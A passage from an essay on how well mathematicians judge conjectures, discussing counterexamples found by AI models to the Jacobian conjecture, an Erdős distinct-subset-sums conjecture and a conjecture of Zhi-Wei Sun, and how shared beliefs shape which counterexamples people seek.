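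Opinion on the Jacobian conjecture was more divided. Arno van den Essen, a specialist on the problem, titled a 1997 survey *To Believe or Not to Believe*. Under the conjecture, a polynomial map from complex n-dimensional space to itself has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. In July 2026, Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had found. It also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, since the map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

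We can't tell from these three cases how accurately mathematicians judge conjectures. Nobody seems to have recorded their probability estimates beforehand, and people may misremember what they expected once they know the answer. Refutations of widely held beliefs also attract more attention than confirmations. The five Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra settled are a slightly better sample, because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance. The model proved three of the statements and disproved two, and both disproofs contradicted what Erdős had conjectured or suspected.

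One of the two was a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his "first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of 2 up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For decades, the largest number in the best known sets was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that for any fraction, however small, some sets have a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

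Checking many cases can mislead people too. In 2013, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that the numbers 2ᵏ − k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, always produce every possible remainder on division by n in fewer than 2(p − 1) terms, where p is the nth prime. In one of the disproofs that Adamczewski lists, a model showed that this fails at n = 550,172. The remainder 63,945 doesn't appear in the first 17,135,926 terms, and 2(p − 1) is no larger than that.

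Shared beliefs also affect which counterexamples people look for. *Remarks on the disproof* points out that the idea behind the unit distance counterexample, using number systems that extend the fractions, was not entirely new. But it was hard to make work, and people who expect a conjecture to be true have less reason to persist with it. So the lack of a counterexample after 80 years of work was weaker evidence for the conjecture than it might seem. A model trained on those people's papers would probably have been just as confident that the conjecture was true.
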